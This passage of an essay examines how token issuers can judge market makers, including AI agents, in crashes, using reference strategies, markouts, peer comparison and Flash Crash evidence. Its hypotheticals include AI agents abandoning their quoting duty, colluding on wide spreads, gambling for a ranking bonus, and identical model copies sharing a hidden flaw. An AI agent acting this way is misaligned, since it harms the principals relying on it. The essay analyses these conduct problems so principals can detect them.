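The added costs would make little difference in the running example. If the price falls in one step, the rebalancer buys 1.45 million tokens at $0.60, for about $873,000. A 0.2% commission and a 2% spread would cost it about $10,500, compared with LVR of $254,000. Market impact, the change in price caused by the rebalancer's own trading, might be a larger cost in a crash. Willetts and Harrington leave it out because it made very little difference in their preliminary tests. The omission is reasonable for an average over three and a half years, but those tests don't show that market impact would be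 small during two hours of panic.

### Valuing each trade a little later

A firm that quotes at its own discretion has no formula to analyze, but it does have a record of its trades. Traders often judge such a record by markouts, which value each trade at the market price a fixed time later, such as ten minutes. For a purchase,

markout = amount bought × (later price − price paid)

and for a sale the sign is reversed. Markouts that are negative on average are a sign of adverse selection.

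Milionis and colleagues show that markouts and rebalancing are almost the same method. If the rebalancing strategy adjusts its holdings only at fixed intervals, the market maker's profit minus the strategy's profit equals the sum of the market maker's markouts, with each trade valued at the end of its interval. A principal can therefore apply the idea behind LVR to any agent that provides a complete, time-stamped list of its trades.

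The result depends heavily on the delay. In the running example, the agent that kept quoting spent $2 million on 2.5 million tokens, an average of $0.80 each. If the market price averaged $0.79 one minute after each purchase, the agent's one-minute markout is −$25,000. The markout on the same purchases is −$500,000 at the end of the crash, when the price is $0.60, and +$500,000 at the end of the month if the price has fully recovered to $1.00. The markout mostly reflects whether the agent's quotes were out of date when the delay is short, but a long delay makes it mostly reflect where the price went, which brings back the market risk that the method was supposed to remove.

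The price a markout starts from also matters. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.7 million trades in four Uniswap pools between June and August 2026. When the market was trending, traders who went with the trend paid 11.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) less than traders who went against it, because the pools' prices lagged the market. Yet the two groups had almost identical five-second markouts, because the paper calculated these from the market price at the time of the trade, after the move that had made the pools' quotes stale. A markout that starts from the price the agent paid or received, as in the formula above, would capture the loss from the stale quote.

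### The agent that served nobody

The references give the following results for the running example, before fees and assuming that the price moves in single steps:

| | Price stays 40% down | Price recovers fully |
|---|---|---|
| Holding, or the agent that stopped quoting | $8.00 million | $10.00 million |
| Constant-product pool | $7.75 million | $10.00 million |
| Rebalancing strategy that copies the pool | $8.00 million | $10.58 million |
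| Agent that kept quoting | $7.50 million | $10.50 million |

If the price stays down, the agent that stopped quoting does as well as holding and beats the pool by a quarter of a million dollars, even though it served nobody in the crash. The pool bought $1.13 million of the asset from sellers and the other agent bought $2 million, so both look worse. All the comparisons, including the one with holding, measure the owner's loss and leave out the service the owner may have been paying for.

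The issuer could divide each strategy's loss by the service it provided, measured in dollars paid to sellers. Relative to holding, the pool lost about 23 cents for every dollar it paid to sellers, and the agent that kept quoting lost 25 cents. The ratios are similar, although the agent's total loss was almost twice the pool's. The agent that left has no ratio because it bought nothing. The measure is crude because it gives the same credit for buying from an arbitrageur as for buying from someone who had nowhere else to sell. Willetts and Harrington cite estimates that arbitrage makes up about 40% of trading volume on Uniswap version 3.

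The pool would also have breached the issuer's contract. It always quotes, but a $10 million constant-product pool will buy only about $12,500 of the asset before the price moves by 0.5%, and the contract requires $100,000. Newer pools can offer more by concentrating their capital near the current price, but they stop trading if the price leaves that range. LVR also grows in proportion to depth, so a pool with eight times the depth would lose about $25,000 on a day with 5% volatility, instead of $3,125. A good human or AI market maker should be able to lose less than the pool by updating its quotes before arbitrageurs reach them. The pool's formula never does this, so it is a reasonable minimum for a market maker to beat.

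A rebalancing strategy copies the agent's holdings, so it also copies any bad decision about how much to hold. For the agent that kept quoting, a strategy that bought the same tokens at $0.79 would end only $25,000 ahead. The other $475,000 of the agent's shortfall against holding would count as market risk, even though the agent chose to take that risk. This isn't a problem for a pool, because its owners agreed to the formula in advance. But an agent that decides how much to buy in a crash also needs to be compared with a reference whose holdings don't depend on its choices, such as holding the assets or a constant-product pool.

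### When the price jumps

The σ²/8 formula assumes that the price moves continuously. Bundi (2026), in *Optimal Block Time for AMM Liquidity Providers under Jump-Diffusion Prices*, drops this assumption and adds sudden jumps. If a jump multiplies the price by e^J, a constant-product pool worth V just before it loses

(V/2) × (e^(J/2) − 1)²

relative to rebalancing. A 40% fall in one jump makes e^(J/2) equal to √0.6, which gives the $254,000 from before. Treating the fall as 40% volatility in the σ²/8 formula gives $200,000, about a fifth too low. No downward jump can cost more than half of V. The pool would reach that limit if the asset became worthless and it had spent all its cash buying it.

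Bundi mainly studies how often a blockchain should process trades. Ethereum processes them in blocks 12 seconds apart, and a pool's price can't change between blocks. Once the pool charges fees, faster blocks reduce its losses from ordinary price movements, but they can't reduce the loss from a jump, because the jump is over before anyone can trade. Using ether prices, Bundi estimates that the pool loses 4.71% of its value a year with 12-second blocks and would still lose at least 1.25% however fast the blocks were. The single 40% jump in the running example costs the pool 2.5% of its value, as much as two years of that minimum, so the annual average is a poor guide to what a crash will cost.

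*Asymptotic Analysis of Trading Fees in CFMM*, another paper from 2026, allows for an even wider range of price behaviour. It expresses the arbitrage loss as a sum over price jumps and concludes that these jumps are the main cause of losses for an owner that has hedged its market risk.

Two other papers from 2026 seem to suggest that jumps matter less, but one of them relies on an approximation that is good only for small jumps. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026) argues that a jump changes the value of the pool and the rebalancing strategy by the same proportion, to leading order, and so cancels out when the two are compared. By Bundi's formula, a 2% fall costs a $10 million pool only about $500. A 40% fall is 20 times as large but costs about 500 times as much, so the approximation fails for the large jumps that matter most here.

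*Riemannian Geometry of Optimal Rebalancing in Dynamic Weight Automated Market Makers* (2026) simulated a pool under continuous prices, prices with jumps, and prices with clustered volatility. With the same annual volatility, all three produced nearly the same expected loss. This fits Bundi's result, because jumps also contribute to measured volatility. Two pools can have the same average loss even if one loses a little every day and the other loses most of it in one afternoon.

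Adadurov and colleagues make the weakest assumptions about prices. Their model requires only that price changes have a finite average size, so it allows jumps and even infinite variance. It calculates the spread a market maker needs to break even on small trades when some customers know that its quote is out of date, rather than following a pool's holdings. In their data, the market price didn't change in 73% of seconds, and then it moved in bursts. Updating a quote every second instead of every 12 seconds reduced the expected price change between updates by 84.5%, while a normal distribution predicts 71.1%. The normal distribution also underestimated the spread needed when 90% of potential trades come from informed customers, which may be closer to a crash than to an ordinary day. The data cover three months and one pair of assets, and most of the authors work for a company called nuconstruct.

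### When the reference price fails

Every reference strategy in this section needs a market price. Milionis and colleagues assume one that everybody can observe, on an exchange that charges no fees and is deep enough to absorb any trade. They argue that the method is still useful when these assumptions are only roughly true, but in a crash they may be far from true.

Trading halts are the clearest case. Suppose the main exchange halts the asset at $0.80 and reopens it an hour later at $0.60. During the halt, the agent keeps quoting on a smaller venue and buys a million tokens at $0.70. It has made $100,000 if the tokens are valued at the last price before the halt, but lost $100,000 if they are valued at the reopening price. The rebalancing strategy has no price at which to trade during that hour. If a principal's software uses the old $0.80 anyway, it will compare the agent with trades that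 nobody could have made.

Prices can also differ between exchanges. If one shows $0.60 after the crash and another shows $0.66, the value of the holder's 5 million tokens differs by $300,000, which is more than the pool's shortfall. The rebalancing comparison is less sensitive to this difference because the pool and the strategy that copies it own the same number of tokens. Even so, if the strategy buys its 1.45 million tokens at $0.66 instead of $0.60, LVR falls from $254,000 to about $167,000.

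Small price differences matter in calm markets too. The pools that Adadurov and colleagues studied trade ether for USDC, but their market price came from an exchange where ether trades for USDT, a different dollar token. The values of the two tokens typically differed by 5 to 10 basis points. Before they corrected for this, the median cost of trading appeared to be between 7.7 and 29.7 basis points, depending on the pool. After the correction, it was between 1.0 and 10.2 basis points.

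To remove market risk from its actual account, and not just from the comparison, an owner must hedge by selling borrowed tokens. The rebalancing strategy buys during a crash, when sellers are plentiful, but the hedge must sell another 1.45 million tokens as the price falls. The owner may be unable to find a buyer, borrow the tokens or post enough collateral. If the exchange forcibly closes the hedge when the price reaches $0.80, the rest of the fall costs the owner at least $1 million. LVR leaves this out, so it can accurately measure what the pool lost to arbitrageurs and still greatly understate what the owner lost.

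The contract can settle part of this by naming several exchanges, stating which price applies during a halt, and requiring results to be calculated at each plausible price. If the judgment changes with the choice of exchange, the issuer shouldn't base a penalty on it. The agent also shouldn't be able to move the price the issuer uses to judge it.

The agent and the issuer should also use separate price feeds. Milionis and colleagues suggest that an AMM could avoid most of its LVR by basing its quotes on a fast feed of market prices, though they warn that the feed could be wrong or manipulated. If the issuer calculates markouts from the same feed, it won't notice the error. If the feed were stuck at $0.80 while the real price was $0.60, the agent would overpay by 20 cents for each token, but its markouts would be zero.

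## When is it fair to judge an agent against its peers?

Another market maker in the same asset goes through the same trading halts, price gaps between exchanges and flood of sellers, so its result reflects these conditions, which a reference strategy leaves out. If the issuer values both firms' accounts at the same prices, a mistake in those prices also affects both. Economists call comparing an agent with its peers relative performance evaluation.

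### Why other firms' results are informative

A principal usually sees an agent's result but not what the agent did, and the result depends partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that a further signal allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the result alone doesn't. Such a signal is worth using even if it is very noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect. One of his examples is a farm whose workers receive a share of the crop. If a natural disaster destroys the crop, the landowner can't tell from the failed harvest how well they worked, so he shouldn't hold them responsible for it.

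In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies this reasoning to peers. Their results are evidence of the conditions the agent faced, though not direct evidence of what it did. The agent's own result already depends on outside conditions, and the peers' results help the principal filter those out. This is Holmström's reply to the accounting principle that people should answer only for what they control, which counts against peer comparison because an agent doesn't control its peers.

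Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing agents is useful only for the information it provides. In this theory, an issuer would gain nothing by ranking its market makers just to motivate them.

### Six agents in the same market

Suppose that six agents make markets in the same asset with the same amount of capital. Agent i's result, as a percentage of its capital, is

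result_i = e_i + c + u_i

where e_i is what its own effort and skill contributed, c is the common shock, which hits every agent in the market alike, and u_i is its individual luck, such as whether a big seller happened to reach its quotes first. Subtracting the average result of the other five agents leaves

(e_i − their average e) + (u_i − their average u).

The common shock cancels out, but the other agents' luck comes in. If the shock has standard deviation σ_c, individual luck has standard deviation σ_u and all of them are independent, then

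noise in the raw result = √(σ_c² + σ_u²)

noise after subtracting the peer average = σ_u × √(1 + 1/5).

With individual luck of 2 percentage points, the noise is:

| Common shock | Raw result | Minus the average of five peers | Minus one peer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

If an agent is 3 points better than each of its peers, luck is normally distributed, and the common shock is 10, the agent's raw result will beat a fixed threshold, set at an average agent's expected result, only about 62% of the time. It will beat the peer average about 91% of the time. When the common shock is 1, comparing the agent with its peers barely helps, and with no common shock it makes the measurement slightly worse. Peer comparison is therefore most useful in stress, when the common shock is large.

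The last row of the table is consistent with Holmström's claim that any informative signal helps, because without a common shock the peers' results carry no information about the agent. When the shock is 1, they carry a little, and the principal should subtract only part of the peer average. The best fraction to subtract is σ_c² ÷ (σ_c² + σ_u²/5), which is about 56% here and lowers the noise from 2.24 to 2.11. When the shock is 10, it is 99%.

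Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved similar results for tournaments, in which pay depends only on rank. Without a common shock, the best tournament is worse for the principal than the best set of separate contracts. With a large enough shock, the tournament is better, and with enough agents it works as well as separate contracts would if the principal could observe the shock. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, also find that relative pay is preferable when the environment is very uncertain.

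Green and Stokey also show that the best tournament doesn't depend on how the common shock is distributed. This especially helps with rare events, because the principal can design the tournament without knowing how likely or severe a crash is. To set a fixed profit threshold, the principal would have to estimate both.

Comparing agents with their peers cancels out their average effort as well as the shock, so six equally careless agents all score zero. In Green and Stokey's model, the principal can work out how hard agents will try, given the prizes on offer, but an actual issuer mostly can't.

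### When the agents make the crash worse

The formula also assumes that the common shock comes from outside the group of agents. In a crash, the agents may cause part of the shock themselves, because each one that stops quoting leaves fewer buyers.

Suppose the asset in the running example has six market makers, each with $5 million in cash and 5 million tokens worth $1 each. Bad news alone would lower the price by 16%, and each agent that leaves lowers it by 4 more percentage points. If all six leave, the price falls 40%, every agent ends with $8 million, and every agent scores zero against its peers. Yet the departures caused 24 of those 40 points and cost each principal $1.2 million.

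Now suppose one agent stays and, as before, spends $2 million on tokens at an average of $0.80. The price falls to $0.64 instead of $0.60, so it loses $400,000 on them.

| | Each agent that leaves | The agent that stays | All six accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six leave | $8.0 million | – | $48.0 million |
| One stays | $8.2 million | $7.8 million | $48.8 million |

The agent that stayed ranks last, $400,000 behind each of the others. Staying left its own principal $200,000 worse off than leaving would have, but it left the six principals $800,000 better off in total. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever staying loses money for the agent and props up the price for the others.

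*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a review of incentive theory, concludes that a principal should compare agents when their results are positively correlated, but should reward them collectively when one agent's effort helps the others. In a calm market, market makers mostly compete for the same trades, so there is little reason to reward them as a group. The two rules conflict in a crash, when market makers' results become more correlated but each one that stays in the market also starts to protect the others. Peer comparison then becomes more precise, but it can reward the wrong conduct.

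Removing the shock can also distort decisions made before the crash. Holmström warns against fully removing oil price changes from oil executives' pay, since this would distort investment and other critical decisions. A market maker makes similar decisions about how much of an asset to carry and how much cash to keep in reserve. If every firm carries too much, they all lose money when the price falls, and a principal who subtracts the shared loss gives them no reason to carry less next time.

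### Copying, gambling and colluding

Judging agents against their peers can also lead them to copy one another. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of herding, in which managers follow each other to protect their reputations. Able managers in the model tend to receive similar information because they all observe the same truth, while poor managers receive noise. Acting like the others therefore makes a manager look able, so managers may follow the group even when their own information points the other way. A market maker that expects a crash to reverse has a similar problem when other firms leave the market. It would share the blame with them if it left and the price recovered, but it would have to explain a loss they avoided if it stayed and the price kept falling.

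An agent that is behind in a ranking may have an incentive to act differently from the others. Suppose that only first place earns a bonus and an agent is $300,000 behind the leader when the crash begins. As in the original example, staying gains $500,000 if the price recovers fully and loses $500,000 if it stays down. With a 30% chance of recovery, staying loses the principal $200,000 on average but gives the agent a 30% chance of the bonus instead of none. Staying does keep the market open, which the principal may have wanted, but the agent would have taken any other gamble with the same odds.

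The evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. *Delegated Portfolio Management, Benchmarking, and the Effects on Financial Markets* (Igan and Pinheiro, 2016) cites research in which fund managers take more risk to beat a benchmark, especially when they are behind, but also a study in which funds with below-average returns moved closer to the average portfolio. Igan and Pinheiro suggest that distance from the target may explain the difference, since managers very far from it take less risk than those nearer to it.

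Igan and Pinheiro's own question is what relative pay does to the market. In their model, two fund managers receive private information about an asset and trade on it. Each manager's pay depends on

own trading profit − γ × the other manager's trading profit,

so γ measures how much the comparison matters. A higher γ makes both managers trade more aggressively on what they know. The market becomes deeper and prices more informative, but the funds' investors earn less. If the managers have to pay for their information, a high γ can also make them stop buying it, which weakens or reverses the improvement in prices. An earlier model by Palomino predicts higher returns for investors, because better-informed funds drive out weaker ones. Igan and Pinheiro assume that all funds are equally able and that none enter or leave.

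Igan and Pinheiro then add a second market with its own pair of managers and an asset whose true value is correlated with that of the first. Raising γ in either market makes the two prices more correlated. They call this contagion, though they acknowledge that the contracts only strengthen an existing link between the assets. The correlation rises because prices reflect more of what the managers know, so the effect is much milder than panic spreading from one market to another. In a related version of the model, including an asset in the benchmark makes its price more volatile. By their formula, a γ of 0.5 raises the price's variance by 20%.

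The managers in this model trade against a market maker rather than acting as one, so its findings don't transfer directly to an issuer's contract. But the model shows that when many principals adopt the same comparison, they can change the prices they use to measure their agents' performance.

Agents can also undermine the comparison by colluding. Holmström notes that comparing people who work together may harm cooperation or lead to collusion. Fleckinger and colleagues liken the temptation to collude to that of rival firms in a fiercely competitive market, and describe how a high performer could share its bonus with a low performer in return for the same favour later. If six market makers all quote the widest spread their contracts allow, they will rank the same as if they all quoted tight spreads, and will earn more on each trade. They may not need an explicit agreement if each can see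 and match the others' prices.

### Six copies of one model

AI agents could produce the same problems without copying each other, colluding or being swayed by a bonus. Suppose all six market makers build their agents on the same model, which tends to mistake a very fast price fall for a faulty data feed. In a crash, all six agents stop quoting for the same bad reason. The average then contains the same mistake as each individual result, so subtracting it removes the mistake completely from each agent's score.

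If the correlation between the agents' individual luck is 0.9 instead of zero, the noise after subtracting the peer average also falls, from 2.2 to about 0.7. A principal looking only at this figure would conclude that the comparison had become three times as precise. It would measure the small remaining differences between the agents more precisely, but the principal would learn less from it about whether any of them was good.

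Human market makers can share mistakes too, since they read the same news and often use similar risk models. Copies of one AI model may share many more, including mistakes that appear only in conditions none of them has met before. If all six copies share a mistake, the issuer can't detect it by comparing them with one another. Copies given different instructions and data could behave differently, so they won't necessarily fail together. But the issuer can't tell from months without a crash how differently they would behave in one.

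### A league table of market makers

Token issuers can already compare market makers with their peers. Forgd, which offers token projects free dashboards for monitoring their market makers, supplies the data for league tables on Tokenomist and the crypto data site DefiLlama. According to Forgd's *Market Maker Leaderboard Documentation*, the tables cover more than 40 market makers and hundreds of contracts. They show how much each firm offers to buy and sell within 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the mid-price, how wide its spreads are and how much it trades.

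In the contract compliance table, a market maker scores 1 each day for every target it meets and 0 for every target it misses. Forgd adds up these scores over the month and across all the firm's contracts, then divides by the number of tests. A firm that meets its targets on 27 days out of 30 scores 90%. To rank the firms, Forgd gives 70% of the weight to the three depth targets, 20% to the spread target and 10% to the number of projects the firm serves, so a firm can move up the table by winning clients.

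The agent in the running example would do well on this measure. Its two-hour absence can make it fail at most one day, so it scores 29 out of 30, or 96.7%. An agent that stayed away for the whole day would get the same score. Once an agent has failed the day, it can't improve its score by returning before the next one. Tokenomist's *How to Read the Market Maker Performance Index* (2026) instead describes uptime as the share of hours in which the agreed depth was in place, which would give the agent 99.7%. An issuer should ask which definition a market maker used for any uptime figure it presents.

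Forgd also combines its measures into an overall grade from AAA to CCC. Uptime counts for 10% of the grade directly and about another 10% through the trading score, while the firm's level of integration with Forgd's systems counts for 15%. A firm can receive the lowest grade because of persistent weakness or missing data. In August 2026, according to Tokenomist, 25 of the 49 listed firms had no trading record in the index because they weren't fully connected.

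Even with complete data, the table wouldn't remove the common shock as Holmström's theory requires, because it averages each firm's results over its own clients' tokens. If one firm's client tokens crashed while another's had a quiet month, the difference between the firms' results is partly luck. The issuer would get a fairer comparison by looking at other market makers in its own token, on the same exchanges and in the same hours.

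Forgd's figures for each firm's share of total depth are closer to this, but they can make a retreat look like an improvement. Suppose a firm supplies $200,000 of a token's $1 million in depth, or 20%. In a crash, it cuts its quotes to $80,000 while total depth falls to $200,000. Its share doubles to 40%, even though it has withdrawn more than half of its own orders. An issuer that wants a reliable buyer also needs to see the dollar amount.

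### Changing the peer group and adding a floor

A more diverse peer group would reveal shared mistakes. Suppose a flaw in one AI model lowers the result of every agent that uses it by 5 points, including the agent being judged. If all five peers use the same model, their average also falls by 5 points and the flaw doesn't show in the comparison. If only two of them do, the average falls by 2 points and the agent ends up 3 points behind. The issuer could look for peers with different models, data suppliers and owners, including firms where people make the main decisions. But the peers must also face the same market, since a firm trading a different asset has its own shocks. Market makers in similar assets could still help show how far prices fell where no market maker left, and so how much of the crash came from outside.

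The issuer could also compare agents with a fixed historical peer group. It would choose in advance an earlier crash and a set of market makers, and record how much of their usual depth those firms kept. If they kept 40% on average and all of today's agents keep 10%, today's agents match each other but fall well short of the earlier group. Today's agents can't lower this standard by leaving together or colluding. The group should include firms that later failed, because a group of only survivors would set the standard too high or reward whatever gamble happened to pay off.

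The disadvantage is that an old result contains none of today's common shock. If the issuer used past profits as its standard, the noise in the six-agent example would go back up to 10.2. Depth relative to a firm's usual level is probably a better measure to compare across crashes, although a firm may have good reason to provide less depth in a more severe crash.

The issuer can also set a floor that applies even when every agent fails. For example, it could require each agent to quote at least $25,000 on each side of the market until that agent's losses from quoting reach $500,000. If all six agents left before reaching that loss limit, they would still tie in the ranking, but all would have breached the floor. The floor works even if the agents are identical, because it doesn't depend on one agent behaving better than the others.

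A floor brings back the problem that peer comparison was meant to solve, because outside events can cause an agent to miss the floor. If the exchange stops working, all six agents stop quoting and none is at fault, like the farm workers after a natural disaster. The peers' results look the same whether the agents couldn't quote or chose not to, so the issuer needs the exchange's records to tell the difference.

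## What have market makers done in real crashes?

Exchange records of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 cover every trade in the futures market where the fall began. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of who bought and who sold.

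### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. It delegated the sale to an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

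This instruction was dangerous because trading volume could rise without any new buyers. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price stabilized, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

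CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the pause started the recovery by letting buyers return (CME Group, 2010). It had a stake in this explanation because it was urging regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. The timing supports the explanation, though. The algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the price began to recover, so the recovery can't be explained by the seller having finished. But we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause.

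### Who kept trading?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records for more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They used the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while keeping their net positions small. Each account stayed in its group on 6 May whatever it did that day, so the results still included accounts that abandoned their usual strategy in the crash. The researchers classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. None of the intermediaries had a duty to quote, because the E-mini market didn't impose one.

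| | High-frequency traders | Less active intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of accounts trading per day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest net position on any of the four days | About 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |
| Shortly before the pause | Sold about 2,000 contracts | Kept what they had bought |

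Both groups bought as the price fell, but neither held a larger position than it had on the earlier days. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, or roughly $300 million. During the fall, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The intermediaries' largest combined position could have absorbed less than a fifth of that. Other traders took most of the rest. Many of them were probably selling the matching shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

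The high-frequency traders sold 2,000 contracts during a further steep drop in the price. The less active intermediaries waited until after the pause to sell. But some of them didn't trade at all on 6 May, and the regulators found that fewer of the group were active during parts of the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether each group changed its behaviour. For every second, they related the change in a group's position to the price change in that second and in the 20 seconds before it, and checked whether this relationship was different during the crash. It was different for the less active intermediaries, but they found almost no sign of a change for the high-frequency traders while the price was falling. That phase lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change.

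But acting as usual wasn't necessarily helpful. On ordinary days, the less active intermediaries tended to buy in the seconds when the price fell, as textbook market makers do, while the high-frequency traders tended to sell. The high-frequency traders were also good at taking other people's quotes just before those quotes became outdated. They normally accounted for 34% of purchases from standing sell orders at the best price, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose. A principal who had hired one of these firms to steady the market would have been disappointed even if the firm followed its normal strategy.

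### Shares without buyers

Some shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share, made up 227 of the 326 affected securities in preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010). Only 12 of the 326 belonged to the S&P 500. Most of the ETFs with cancelled trades had traded at stub quotes, the nominal offers that nobody expected to be accepted.

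Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, cite a claim that many high-frequency firms switched off their algorithms and left the stock market that afternoon. This is compatible with what Kirilenko and colleagues found, because they studied futures rather than stocks.

*The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* offers a little evidence on whether a duty to quote keeps market makers trading in a crash. It found that the New York Stock Exchange's share of trades rose significantly on the day of the crash, which is consistent with traders withdrawing elsewhere. Unlike the E-mini, the exchange had a designated market maker for every stock, a firm with a contractual duty to quote. But the exchange also differed from its rivals in other ways, and its larger share doesn't show that the trades took place at good prices.

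### Three grades for one afternoon

The E-mini session that Kirilenko and colleagues studied lasted 405 minutes. A daily presence target of 95% would have allowed an intermediary to be away for 20 minutes, so it could have missed the whole 13-minute fall and still met the target. An intermediary that left at 2:32 and returned at 3:08 would have scored 91% for the day and failed, although the absence would barely have lowered a monthly average. We can't calculate any account's real score from their data, which include completed trades but not the orders that nobody accepted.

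Comparing the high-frequency traders' late sale with a reference strategy of keeping the contracts gives a clearer grade, but the grade depends on luck. Each contract gains or loses $50 when the index moves by one point, so 2,000 contracts gain or lose $100,000. If the price later stood 30 points above their sale price, the traders ended $3 million worse off than if they had kept the contracts. Had the pause failed and the price fallen by another 30 points, the same sale would have left them $3 million better off.

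The result of a peer comparison depends on which figures the principal compares. The high-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, which looks like a retreat, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. Neither figure shows whether they were buying from a desperate seller or selling too. Comparing the two groups' positions does, because one group sold before the pause and the other held on. A principal that compared the high-frequency traders only with one another could have missed this difference if most of them sold.

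### When everyone leaves at once

We can't tell from one afternoon whether market makers usually behave this way. Anand and Venkataraman (2015), in *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making*, used detailed trading records from the Toronto Stock Exchange and found that market makers scale back together when conditions are unfavourable, so liquidity falls in many stocks at the same time. This happens even in large stocks and among the most active firms.

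Anand and Venkataraman found that market makers participated more and earned more when a stock was more volatile, contrary to what regulators tend to assume. High volatility on its own therefore wasn't one of those unfavourable conditions, and an exemption that applies whenever volatility is high may excuse market makers when many would have been glad to stay. The finding is an average, however, and may not hold in extreme conditions.

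*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that, on average, high-frequency traders helped during extreme price moves by taking the other side when most others were buying or most were selling. They did this only when a single stock had an extreme move. When several stocks did at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the extreme moves.

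One likely reason is that a firm's capital has to cover all its markets. Suppose a firm makes markets in 100 stocks and is willing to hold at most $10 million of shares. If one stock crashes, the firm can spend the whole $10 million on it. If all 100 crash, the firm has an average of $100,000 for each, which is 99% less, even though it has become no more cautious.

This matters for an issuer that judges a market maker by how it handled an earlier crash in one asset. The firm may have quoted throughout, lost little against a reference strategy and outranked its peers, all because its other markets were quiet. In a general crash, it might fail a presence rule in dozens of assets yet look normal in a peer comparison because every other firm had run short of capital too. None of the three standards measures how many assets share the same risk limit, so the issuer could ask the firm.

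Researchers don't fully agree on whether high-frequency traders make crashes worse. In *HFTs and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting a second and a half in 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010. They describe the traders' behaviour as ambiguous overall. But by one measure, the balance between buying and selling, they found that high-frequency traders made these extreme moves significantly worse and other traders helped prices recover, which they note contradicts Brogaard and colleagues. The choice of time window can greatly affect the result. A firm that sells for the first second and a half and buys for the next minute makes the crash worse over the short window but may look helpful over the long one.

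### What a duty changes

Anand and Venkataraman also found that Toronto's designated market maker reduced the shortages that arose when other market makers withdrew together, in both large and small stocks. This could be due to its duty, the kind of firm that takes on the role, or the privileges that come with it. To separate these explanations, researchers need a change in duties that the market makers didn't choose.

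In July 2015, technical faults halted two US exchanges in the same week while the others stayed open. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) compared the two halts. Liquidity in the market as a whole didn't change when the halt removed only voluntary market makers, but it fell on the other exchanges as well when the halt removed designated ones. According to Bessembinder and colleagues' account of an earlier version of the paper, spreads also widened more in stocks where the designated market maker had previously done a larger share of the trading.

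Bessembinder and colleagues accept the interpretation but call the evidence indirect. The halt that removed the designated market makers closed the whole New York Stock Exchange, where companies list their shares and where most price discovery has traditionally happened. Some trading firms also keep their computers next to the exchange's own. Closing the exchange could therefore have widened spreads even if nobody had a duty to quote.

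Bessembinder and colleagues' own test uses a volume threshold in the exchange's rulebook. If a stock averaged at least a million shares a day in the previous month, its designated market maker must match the best price in the market 10% of the time. Below a million, the requirement rises to 15%, and the exchange pays the market maker 0.35 cents instead of 0.30 for each share it supplies. Everyone's trading counts towards the volume, so neither the market maker nor the company decides which side of the threshold a stock falls on. The test can therefore compare the same stock in months just above and just below the threshold.

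In months with the stricter contract, spreads were narrower, depth was greater and more trades took place at prices better than the best quotes. Prices were also more efficient over short intervals. To rule out quieter months alone as the explanation, a further test repeated the analysis with imaginary cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 million shares, where the contract doesn't change, and found no significant effects.

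The change in the contract is small. An extra 5% of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day is about 20 minutes, and the higher payment is worth $50 on 100,000 shares. The change can have a large effect because other market makers respond to it. Most of the improvement occurred on other exchanges, and the New York Stock Exchange lost market share. Bessembinder and colleagues argue that this happened because a trader on another exchange can buy shares more confidently if it knows that the designated market maker will probably be there to buy them from it.

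Conversely, when one market maker leaves, the others find it harder to get rid of unwanted shares, so they have more reason to leave too. In the earlier example of six agents in a crash, each departure lowered the price by a fixed amount. If each departure also encourages others to leave, the first agent to leave does more harm than the loss of its own orders alone would cause, and the agent that stays does more good than its own orders alone would do.

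These results are the strongest evidence that contracts change what happens in a market, but the duty and the payment change at the same cutoff, so the test can't show which one caused the effect. The test also mostly covers ordinary months, when quoting at the best price for 20 more minutes is cheap. In a crash, the duty might become much more valuable to other traders, or so expensive that the market maker would rather accept the penalty.

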